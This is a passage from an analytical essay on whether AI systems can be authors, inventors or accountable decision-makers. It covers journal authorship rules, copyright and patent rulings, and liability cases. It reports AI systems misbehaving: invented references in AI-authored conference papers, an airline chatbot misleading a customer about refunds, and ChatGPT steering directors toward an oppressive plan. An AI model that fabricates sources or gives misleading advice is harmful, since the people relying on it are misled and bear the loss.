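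Final approval is a decision right. Every author must give it, so each can veto the text. If one of six authors refuses, the other five must change the paper or publish it without that person's name. Removing a name is harder after submission, because editors should then ask for a signed agreement from all the authors, including the one who is leaving.

Current AI systems can meet the first two criteria. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data and writes the manuscript.

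It is less clear whether a model can meet the third criterion. Researchers can ask a model whether it approves a manuscript, but its answer counts as approval only if a refusal would have consequences. If the researchers reword the question until the model agrees, its approval is nominal, as a SKAI ballot would be if an employee reran it until the answer was convenient. Researchers could instead treat a refusal as binding, which would give the model a real veto over their paper, and there is no technical obstacle to doing so.

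ICMJE also tells researchers not to disqualify a colleague from authorship by denying them the chance to draft or approve the paper. If that rule applied to software, a team could not exclude an AI system just by never asking for its approval. The case for exclusion therefore has to rest on the fourth criterion, which requires authors to agree to be accountable for the work.

An AI agent could do much of the practical work that the accountability criterion requires. If a reader questions a figure, the agent can rerun the analysis and draft a correction, perhaps faster than a person would. But the criterion also requires a commitment, and an AI system is badly placed to make one. Its developer may retire it, and a new session may have no memory of the paper. Better memory could solve those problems, but the system would still have no job, money or reputation of its own to lose if its answer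 were false. ICMJE says chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

### ChatGPT as a listed author

In December 2022 a preprint on ChatGPT's performance in the US medical licensing exam listed ChatGPT as its third author. An essay in *Oncoscience* the same year, on the drug rapamycin and Pascal's wager, listed ChatGPT ahead of its only human author. *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023), a *Nature* news story published that January, reported at least four such articles. When the exam study appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* later in 2023, ChatGPT was no longer listed as an author.

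Publishers reacted within weeks. Springer Nature announced that none of its journals, including *Nature*, would accept a language model as a credited author, according to NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023). The *Science* journals banned both AI authors and AI-written text, but lifted the ban on text in November. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that researchers could now use AI in their studies and writing if they disclosed this in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. The new policy still didn't allow AI systems to be listed as authors, so the editors evidently had reasons for excluding them that didn't depend on objecting to AI-written text.

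### What the rules now require

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, objects on ethical and legal grounds that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a work and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences (COPE, 2023). The exam study illustrates the conflict-of-interest problem because it assessed ChatGPT's performance and listed ChatGPT as an author. ChatGPT could have generated a declaration, but nobody could have held it liable for a false one. The licensing problem seems less fundamental, because a human co-author can sign a licence.

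COPE's 2026 code of conduct has no separate provision on AI. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that specific references to AI might have been out of date by publication, and that general principles such as transparency and accountability should cover it. COPE's retraction guidance is more specific, recommending that journals retract papers when they have serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, or when the authors concealed AI involvement, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

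Springer Nature's current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* calls human accountability "non-transferable" and sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red. Polishing a paper's language is green. Suggesting an experimental method is amber, so a person must verify the suggestion and disclose it. Assigning authorship or accountability to an AI system, or letting one replace scholarly judgement, is red. Researchers who used generative AI in a study must describe that use in the methods section and add a declaration that they take full accountability for the work.

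ICMJE also requires researchers to disclose their use of AI and forbids them to list or cite an AI system as an author. In January 2026, it added a section on AI to its recommendations. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, part of that section, failure to disclose the use of AI may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference at which AI reviewers could reject papers, reversed the usual rule against AI authorship. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that submitted a paper there, calls it the first venue to require AI authorship. The first author had to be an AI system that had contributed substantially to the planning, execution and writing, though people could be co-authors. Among the accepted papers, 73% credited a single model and 27% credited several, and most teams used general-purpose commercial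 models.

The authors also had to disclose how much of the work the AI had done in each of four stages (hypothesis, experimental design, data analysis and writing). They placed each stage in one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. People contributed more to the hypotheses and designs, and left more of the analysis and writing to the models.

Bianchi and colleagues report that 23.3% of submissions were in the highest AI band at every stage, but only 14.9% of accepted papers were. The conference therefore accepted about seven of about 59 such submissions, or 12%, compared with about 21% of the rest. Human involvement may well have improved the papers, as Bianchi and colleagues suggest. But the percentages are the authors' own estimates, and there is no agreed method for measuring how much of a hypothesis came from a machine.

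An automated check searched the web for every reference in the 253 complete submissions. In 142 of them, it failed to find at least one reference. The organisers posted these concerns on the public review site. Bianchi and colleagues say that human co-authors need to check references carefully, but they describe no rule about who answers for an error that gets through. In practice, only the human co-authors could answer for it. Human co-authors presented the 14 highlighted papers, and the report on the conference has five human authors and no AI authors.

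The article that *Nature* published about The AI Scientist in March 2026 followed the ordinary convention, listing eight people and no AI as authors. This is consistent with the ICMJE criteria, since the article is a report by people about something they built. The criteria are harder to apply to one of the system's own manuscripts, which passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls that manuscript "fully AI-authored", while Sakana AI, the company behind much of the research, calls it "fully AI-generated". If the system supplied the idea, the experiments and the text, it is unclear what the people contributed to the paper.

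### Credit in exchange for answerability

Authors receive credit, which brings them jobs and grants, and in return they answer for what they publish. Readers who can't repeat an experiment rely on that accountability. Robert Pennock, a philosopher of science, describes authorship as more about authorising the paper as a fair representation of the evidence than about writing the text (Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*). On this view, the third and fourth criteria are the core of authorship, and someone who typed every word of a paper might still not be its author.

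In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI research agents do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. He says scientists who use these agents must oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

Naming an AI as an author can do harm even if its human co-authors remain fully responsible, because readers may shift some of the blame to the AI. Suppose an invented reference harms a human author's reputation as much as losing ten hours of work would, and checking the references takes three hours. If 56% of unchecked papers contain an invented reference, which was the rate at Agents4Science if every flag was correct, the expected loss from skipping the check is 5.6 hours, so checking is worthwhile. If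 readers put half the blame on the AI, where it deters nobody, the author's expected loss falls to 2.8 hours, and the author does better not to check.

A paper could list an AI system as an author and state that the system carries no responsibility. Kornai (2026), in *ClawXiv*, does something close to this. He lists AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, as co-authors because of their intellectual contributions, but he reviewed and accepted every AI-written revision himself. He also acknowledges that none of the models has its own cryptographic key for signing work or any continuity apart from its platform. Anyone who reads his statement knows whom to ask about a mistake, but most people encounter a paper as a list of names in a citation or database, which doesn't show which of them can answer for the work. If the practice spread, readers could no longer assume that a listed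 author takes responsibility for the work.

### Large collaborations

Human authors often fall short of this standard too. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors, few of whom could have checked more than a small part of it. If each of them can be an author, it seems inconsistent to exclude an AI system that did most of the work on a smaller paper.

ICMJE makes no exception for large groups. Everyone named as an author must meet all four criteria, approve the final manuscript and be able to take public responsibility for it. Authors do not have to check everything personally, but they should know which colleagues are responsible for which parts and have confidence in those colleagues' integrity. If someone questions a detector's calibration, colleagues can therefore refer the question to one another until it reaches a person who did the calibration and whose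 career would suffer if it were faked.

An AI system's contribution breaks that chain unless a person has taken responsibility for it. Researchers can reasonably trust a colleague partly because the colleague also has something at stake, but their trust in a model has to rest on testing it or checking its output. The comparison with large collaborations does show that many human approvals are nominal. Journals therefore have good reason to be stricter about people who sign papers they haven't read, but little reason to accept an AI system as an author, since it can't answer for the paper.

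### Papers without a qualified author

A more serious objection is that exclusion hides how much the AI decided. At Agents4Science, 56.7% of submissions reported that AI did most of the work at every stage. An ordinary journal would have listed only the people, with the same byline as if they had done everything. *AICID* (2026) argues that editors and databases cannot tell AI authors from human ones. It proposes giving AI scientists unique identifiers but does not settle whether they should be authors.

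If applied strictly, the criteria may even leave a paper with no author. If AI did at least 95% of the work at each stage of a submission, the AI would fail the fourth criterion. The person who started it may fail the first, since ICMJE does not consider general supervision enough for authorship. That person then has a reason to exaggerate their contribution. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* describes a related worry about a "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on AI agents leaves no clear human responsible for errors.

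Journals could close this gap by counting thorough verification as a substantial contribution. A scientist who reran the experiments and checked the proofs would then qualify as an author, while one who only started the AI system would not. This fits Pennock's idea of authorising a paper, and it would credit people for the work that AI-generated research most needs from them.

### Contributor statements

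Journals can already record each person's part in a paper through a *contributor statement*, which often uses the 14 roles of the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), such as software, methodology and validation. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a finding that about 850,000 papers from 2024 used these roles, or 22.5% of that year's publications with full text in a prominent database. The statements are partly meant to expose *ghost authors*, who did substantial work without credit, and *gift authors*, who received credit but did no work. If a person signs a paper that an AI system mostly wrote and doesn't disclose this, the system resembles a ghost author and the person may resemble a gift author.

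*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a machine contribution statement that names the system and its version, describes its roles and states how much initiative it took. The system would have a permanent, citable identity, and human guarantors would vouch for the paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds that the record should name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. This seems more valuable, because a general promise that "the authors" are accountable lets each author assume that another one checked the code.

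These statements address much of the objection about hidden work, but a list of roles does not show who made the decisions. "Methodology: AI" could mean that a model proposed ten methods and a scientist spent a week choosing one, or that the scientist accepted the first suggestion without reading it. A useful statement would record who proposed each important choice, who accepted it and what alternatives they considered.

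Authors also have reasons to understate the AI's part. If a model determined a paper's conclusions, disclosing this would reveal a use that Springer Nature prohibits, while hiding it would risk a retraction only if someone found out. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* makes some checking possible by allowing its journals to ask authors for their prompts and the resulting outputs. A log kept automatically during the research would be better evidence than prompts the authors selected afterwards.

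### The record and the signature

Other institutions can also separate the record of who did the work from the signature of whoever answers for it. At a grant-making foundation, the record would show which version of the system assessed an application, what it recommended and whether anyone changed the result. The signer would be a person who had seen the evidence and could have refused to sign. MoltJournal already separates the two, and Törnberg recommends the same for institutions of AI agents generally.

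In Utah's prescription pilots, the doctor named on a prescription may never have seen the file. The signature therefore needs an accompanying record, because the name alone would mislead a pharmacist about who judged the case. Samruk-Kazyna's reports, by contrast, openly list SKAI as a board member but do not identify a person who answers for its votes.

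## What copyright and patent rulings say about who decided

Journals reserve authorship for people who can answer for a paper. Copyright law instead uses "author" to settle who first owns a work and can stop others from copying it. To identify the author, courts and officials have to work out who made the creative choices, so their reasoning is useful for telling whether a person or a machine really made a decision.

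### Thaler v. Perlmutter

In May 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused because no human being had created the work. Thaler agreed that the picture lacked a traditional human author, but argued that the law shouldn't require one.

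As a fallback, Thaler argued that he stood in the same relation to his machine as an employer does to its staff. American law treats an employer, which can be a company, as the author of what its staff create in their jobs, a rule known as *work made for hire*. The Copyright Office's review board replied that Thaler had no contract with the machine. In 2023 a district court added that the rule requires a copyright for the employer to claim, and the machine's work had never had one.

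The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges inferred the meaning from the rest of the Act. A copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and after the author's death a surviving spouse or children can exercise certain rights. The owner must sign any transfer, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. These rules make little sense for a machine, and where the Act does mention machines, it treats them as tools that people own and repair.

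Some human authors would fail these tests too. The judges acknowledged that an author need not have children, and that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books while the law barred them from owning the copyrights. They relied on the provisions taken together and on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act. A commission that Congress set up to study new technology compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, able to do only what someone directs it to. The comparison is good evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, even though it doesn't describe today's AI systems well.

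The judges rejected the work-for-hire argument because the Act says an employer is "considered" the author, which they took to mean that a human must create the work before the law treats anyone else as its author. A publisher can therefore own the copyright in a book even if none of its managers made a creative choice, as long as an employee did. If the publisher replaces that employee with software, it has no one to acquire the copyright from.

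Thaler also warned that refusing protection would discourage creative work. The judges answered that machines don't respond to economic incentives, and that people can still own what they make with an AI system's help.

The ruling does not establish how much AI help rules out copyright. Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had built and directed the machine, but he had not made that argument to the Copyright Office, and the judges declined to consider it. They therefore ruled only on a picture with no human author. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) calls it "an easy case making good law". JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) points out that the amount of human involvement copyright requires will depend on the facts of future cases.

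On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the government had advised the Court to turn the case down, while people on both sides of the debate had asked it for clarity. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so another appeals court could still disagree with the one in Washington, though that seems unlikely for a work that no person claims to have made.

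### Control over expression

In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office published a report that tried to define how much human contribution AI output needs to qualify for copyright. It had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the output qualifies only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

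The word "expressive" matters because copyright never covers ideas. Anyone may paint a cat in a dressing gown, and each painter owns only their own version. The Office tested a detailed prompt for such a picture and listed the details that the prompt had left to the system. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, these included the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, as well as an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that the person had supplied an idea and the system had turned it into a picture.

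In the US Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt 50 times doesn't strengthen a claim to authorship, because it gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over what each one contains. The effort involved is also irrelevant, since American copyright law doesn't grant protection for hard work alone.

People can still hold copyright in parts of a work made with AI. Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works* lists three such parts from the report: human work that remains perceptible in the output, a person's creative changes to the output, and a person's creative selection or arrangement of the material. Using AI merely to assist does not forfeit protection, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*.

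The report limits its finding about prompts to systems that were generally available when it was written. Image models released since early 2025 can change one detail of a picture on request and leave the rest alone. A person who specifies the pose, the light and the colour of the coat in 40 separate corrections has determined far more of the picture than someone who types one sentence and accepts the result. Many more users could therefore pass the Office's test even if the test stays the same. In practice, fewer could pass, because a model that fills in missing details well gives people less reason to specify anything.

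### A comic book and a prize-winning picture

Copyright can protect only part of a work, as with the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the story and used Midjourney, an AI image generator, to make the pictures. The Copyright Office registered the whole book, then cancelled that registration in February 2023. In a letter quoted by The Verge, it accepted that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the words and pictures, but found that the individual images had no human author.

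Kashtanova chose which pictures to use, in what order and beside which words, and that was enough for a copyright in the arrangement. The copyright does not cover the individual pictures, which Kashtanova did not draw, so in principle a stranger may print one of them on a T-shirt but may not reproduce the book.

A harder case concerns a picture that Jason Allen made with Midjourney in 2022, which won an award at a state fair. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each produced four images. He picked one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register his changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen refused and sued in Colorado.

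The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, but is not the painter. As evidence that prompts don't determine the expression, the Office cites a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" that produced 12 green owl-shaped jugs, each different in form, shade and eye colour. It also argues that Allen's first 623 prompts apparently had no influence on how Midjourney handled the last one. After each prompt, he could only accept the whole image or try again.

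An author doesn't have to do the physical work, though. The Office itself cites a case in which a man had a printing firm combine several maps. An appeals court held that he could be the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printers had only carried it out. The dispute is therefore about how much of the final picture followed from Allen's instructions.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen replies that the Office holds AI users to a standard it has never applied to photographers, who own their pictures even when luck plays a large part. This is his best argument, since photographers don't have to prove that they intended everything in the frame. But a photographer normally chooses at least the angle, the framing and the moment. When the Supreme Court first upheld copyright in a photograph, in 1884, it relied on the photographer's choices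 of pose, costume and light. Allen has not claimed that he specified how many people appear in his picture or what they wear. He also refused to disclose his prompts, so nobody can check how closely the image followed them. That makes his case a poor test of how far detailed prompting can go toward establishing authorship.

By June 2026 both sides had finished their written arguments, but the judge had not yet ruled. Frankfurt Kurnit expects this to be the first court decision to directly address how much human direction is enough.

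### China and the United Kingdom

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion about prompts. In *Li v. Liu*, Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger had used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li had made enough creative choices to be the picture's author by selecting and ordering the prompts, setting the software's parameters and adjusting both after seeing the first results. It agreed with the Americans that an AI model cannot be an author, and it also rejected the model's developers, who had contributed nothing to this picture. The blogger had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

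In later rulings, Chinese courts have still let users own AI pictures but have been stricter with those who lack evidence of having shaped them. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped structure on a waterfront, whose maker had revised the prompts and edited the output. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, finding too little original human input. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim over an image of a cat pendant because the claimant had no original record of making it, only a reconstruction produced afterwards.

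Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. The legal author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation. Copyright in these works lasts 50 years, instead of the author's life plus 70 years.

Under this rule, a person can qualify as the author by setting up the process, even if they decided nothing about the result. An institution could leave every creative choice to a machine and, in principle, still own the output. It is less clear who makes the "arrangements" for a modern AI system, since the developer trained it, the institution pays for it and an employee wrote the prompt. In *Nova v. Mazooma*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court held that the person who designed and programmed the game had made the arrangements for the images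 on the screen, and that a player did not become the author of those images by playing. By analogy, a developer might have a claim to what its customers generate, though commercial contracts usually assign any such rights to the customer.

Section 9(3) also fits badly with the requirement that a work be original, which British courts now take to mean that it is the author's own intellectual creation. If a work by definition has no human author, it is hard to see whose creation it could be. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government favoured removing the protection unless someone could show that it had benefits. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required ministers to report on copyright and AI, did not change the section.

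### Inventors

Thaler also applied for patents in many countries, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. In 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that an inventor must be human. The UK Supreme Court agreed in December 2023. It also rejected Thaler's claim that he was entitled to the inventions because he owned the machine, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The judges held that this principle applies to physical property, not ideas. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the following year. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, though its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves one.

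As with the picture, Thaler had insisted that no person was responsible, so the courts did not have to decide how much a human inventor must contribute. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that applied a test for joint inventors and required a person to make a significant contribution. In November 2025 it withdrew that guidance and classed AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. An invention now qualifies if a person *conceived* it, meaning that they formed in their own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

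Calling the system a tool does not settle the difficult cases. Suppose an AI system proposes a complete molecule and a method of making it, and a chemist sees that the proposal would work. The chemist now has a definite idea of the invention, but got it from the system's output. If a human colleague had proposed the same thing, the colleague would be the inventor. The patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so a doubtful claim of inventorship may go unexamined until a competitor challenges the patent in court.

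### An anthology with an AI editor

These rulings also affect institutions that give an AI system editorial power. Suppose an American press wants to publish 20 ghost stories, chosen from 500 that are out of copyright. Anyone may reprint the stories, so apart from the cover and any introduction, the press can own only the choice of stories and their order. American law protects such a selection if it shows some creativity, which an alphabetical list of everybody in town does not.

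In the first case, an AI editor makes the decision. It reads all 500 stories, picks 20 and puts them in order, and the book goes to the printer. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, the selection has no copyright because it has no human author. A rival could publish the same stories in the same order under a new title, and the press could not protect the selection. The work-made-for-hire rule would not help, because no employee made the choice.

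The loss would be smaller with stories by living writers, because each writer's copyright would be unaffected and a rival would need permission for all 20. The press could keep a rival from getting that permission by buying exclusive rights. So a publisher loses most from using an AI editor when choosing well is the main thing the publisher adds.

Detailed instructions might preserve the copyright, but only if they determine which stories are included. Suppose the press asks for stories set at sea, written by women before 1900 and arranged by date. If exactly 20 of the 500 stories fit, the press has determined the whole list and the AI system has only applied the press's rule, though a court might find such a simple rule uncreative. If 90 fit, the system decides which 70 to leave out.

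If the AI editor draws up a shortlist of 60 and a human editor reads them, picks 20 and orders them, the human editor's claim to the selection looks as good as Kashtanova's. That claim does not extend to the shortlist.

The press may prefer a cheaper arrangement in which the AI editor proposes the finished list of 20 stories and a person signs it. The press could then truthfully state in its charter that a human editor makes every final decision. But there are more than 10⁵³ ways to choose and order 20 stories from 500. A person who only approves or rejects one list is choosing between two options after the system has eliminated every other list.

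The Copyright Office's argument against Allen would apply here. The Office contends that he "cannot adopt expression he did not author", and cites a case in which a home builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch and later approved the finished plans. The appeals court held that the builder was not an author of the plans. If approval did not make the builder an author, a signature probably won't give the press a copyright in the AI editor's list.

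| How the press chooses the stories | Likely copyright in the selection, on the Office's approach |
|---|---|
| The AI editor picks and orders 20 | None |
| The AI editor picks 20 and a person signs the list unread | Probably none |
| The AI editor picks 20, and a person replaces five and changes the order | Probably only in the person's changes |
| The AI editor shortlists 60, and a person picks and orders 20 | In the choice from the 60 and in the order |

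The analogy with pictures and floor plans is imperfect, because choosing the stories is the creative act in an anthology, whereas someone who approves a picture has not painted it. A human editor who has read all 500 stories, considered replacing several of the 20 and decided to keep them all has arguably selected them, though no court seems to have ruled on this. The editor's selection would be hard to prove, because the published list would be identical to the machine's. Notes on the stories considered and rejected would help, and the Chinese claimant with the cat pendant lacked comparable records when they were needed.

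Concealing the AI system's part would be risky. Allen's application did not mention Midjourney, and the Copyright Office found out because his picture had been in the news. Applicants must disclaim AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and a court can invalidate a registration if the claimant knowingly failed to exclude somebody else's work. A press that registered the machine's list as its own might not discover that its registration could be invalidated until it sued the rival.

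A British press would have slightly better prospects. Section 9(3) might make the press the author of the list because it arranged for the system to choose. However, British law probably counts an anthology as a database, and a database has copyright only if its selection or arrangement is the author's own intellectual creation. The UK and the EU also have a separate 15-year database right, which does not depend on a human author because it protects investment instead of creativity. The investment in collecting, checking or presenting the contents must be substantial, and a press whose AI editor reads 500 stories in an hour may have invested too little to qualify.

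### Ownership, power and blame

*Thaler* does not prevent a press from letting an AI editor choose which stories to publish. The editor's authority comes from the press's own rules, and its rejections stand whether or not anyone owns the copyright in the resulting selection. For some institutions, losing that copyright hardly matters. A free online encyclopedia that already lets everyone copy its articles gives up little if software selects the ones for its front page.

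Owning a work is equally poor evidence that the owner decided anything. An employer owns what its staff write even if no manager has read it, and section 9(3) can give the press ownership of a list it had no part in choosing.

Liability is also separate from authorship. If the AI editor writes an introduction that defames a living person, the press can't defend itself by pointing out that the text has no author. The introduction could also infringe another writer's copyright without being protected by copyright itself. Most decisions that institutions give to AI systems produce no creative work. For instance, Kazakhstan's company law determines whether SKAI's vote on the Samruk-Kazyna board counts, and that law would be the same even if courts everywhere accepted machines as authors.

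## Who answers for an AI system's decision

If an AI editor defames somebody in a book, the press that printed it has to pay damages. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong, so it involves more than paying. The injured person may also want to know how the sentence got into the book, have it removed from the next printing, and see somebody punished.

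### Four parts of accountability

*Explaining* a decision means giving the reasons for it. An AI system can retrieve the file it assessed and reassess it with one fact changed to see whether that fact mattered. But only the people who chose to let software make this kind of decision can justify that choice.

Correcting a decision requires authority as well as effort. An AI system can re-examine a thousand old files overnight, but it can reopen them only if the institution allows it. If the institution refuses, a court may order the correction. In March 2026 a Delaware judge found that the chief executive of the game publisher Krafton had used ChatGPT to plan the removal of a studio's head and avoid a $250 million bonus (Fortune, 2026). Krafton had followed most of the chatbot's recommendations. According to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take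 Over Plaintiff Company* (2026), the judge reinstated the studio's head, gave the studio more time to earn the bonus and left damages for later.

Current AI systems own no money, so they cannot compensate the people they harm. To be punished, a system would need something to lose. An operator can switch a system off, which prevents it from repeating the harm, or retrain it, which may change its behaviour more reliably than a fine changes a person's. But there is little reason to think that the prospect of either makes a system more careful beforehand, and retraining does not satisfy a victim who wants the wrongdoer to suffer.

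| Part | What an AI system can do | What a person or organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Retrieve records and test which facts mattered | Justify using the system |
| Correcting | Re-examine files and find similar errors | Reopen decisions and change the rules |
| Compensating | Calculate the loss | Pay |
| Being punished | Stop or change when its operator intervenes | Lose money, office or liberty |

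### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but received no refund.

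In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the claim, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada owed Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price paid for the flights and the reduced rate, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

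Moffatt got compensation, but the other parts of accountability were less complete. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and nobody was punished.

Rivers found the airline negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence, and a customer who reasonably believed the chatbot would then bear the loss. *Strict liability*, under which a company pays whether or not it was careful, would protect that customer.

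### Directors who rely on AI

Company directors owe their duties personally, so they can't defend a bad decision by saying software made it. The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI, *ASIC v Bekier*, concerned the casino group Star Entertainment and its handling of money-laundering risks. According to *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026), Justice Michael Lee found in March 2026 that the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, had breached his duty of care in four of seven alleged instances, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, in all three of hers. Lee cleared the seven non-executive directors.

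None of these findings depended on AI, which came up because the directors complained that they could not be expected to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. Lee replied that a board can control what it receives, and that transparent use of new technology might reduce the overload (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*). But he warned boards not to tolerate private, unregulated reliance on AI summaries, and wrote that technology "cannot displace judgment" (quoted by the website Shadow AI Watch). Other courts need not follow these remarks, since the result did not depend on them.

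The court in this case also imposed a kind of punishment that an AI system cannot receive. It disqualified both executives and ordered them to pay penalties and 45% of the regulator's costs, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, examines what would happen if directors left a decision to AI. The statute lets Australian directors delegate their powers to a committee, a colleague, an employee or "any other person", but not to an AI system, because it is not a person. A director who delegates to an employee answers for what the employee does, unless the director had good grounds to believe that the employee was reliable and competent. Bell leaves open whether this defence would still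 apply if the employee merely passed the task to a chatbot.

Two other defences look equally weak. Directors may rely on advice from staff and professionals, but only after assessing it independently, which is difficult when nobody can trace how a model reached its answer. The *business judgment rule* protects honest decisions that turn out badly, if the director made a judgment and rationally believed in it. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that this rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation. An AI system could therefore gain real authority over an Australian company while the company's directors kept all the liability.

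### Acting on ChatGPT's advice

*WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, decided in New South Wales in July 2026, concerned directors who acted on a chatbot's advice. Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor ran a defence consultancy called Lanmar, and each controlled a third of its shares. In 2025 Drebber and O'Connor became dissatisfied with Landes's work and asked ChatGPT what to do. Cole and Cooper describe the resulting plan, entitled "HR problem resolution", in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*. The plan treated Landes as an underperforming employee, although he was a director and his company was a shareholder. It also suggested diverting opportunities to companies that excluded him, which could have breached the other two directors' own duties.

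Landes objected in writing that he was a director, not staff, but the two men continued. They hired people without him, took over the finances, told the company's bankers not to speak to him and shut him out of an important naval tender. Justice Ashley Black held that excluding Landes without a reasonable offer for his company's shares was oppressive. He wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, according to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. Because neither side had proved what the shares were worth, he appointed a receiver to sell the whole company's shares on the open market.

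ChatGPT had no right to decide anything at Lanmar, but its mistaken definition of the problem shaped the months that followed. Drebber and O'Connor bore the consequences because they had chosen the adviser and carried out the plan. If a solicitor had given them the same advice, they could probably have sued, and the solicitor would have been insured. When free advice from a chatbot is wrong, usually no one compensates the user.

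### The responsibility gap

Lanmar's directors could have checked ChatGPT's advice with a lawyer, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be nobody who could have prevented the harm. He reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine has that control, and so does an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the maker, and its rules may not exist in any form that people can read. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour, it is unfair to blame either of them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

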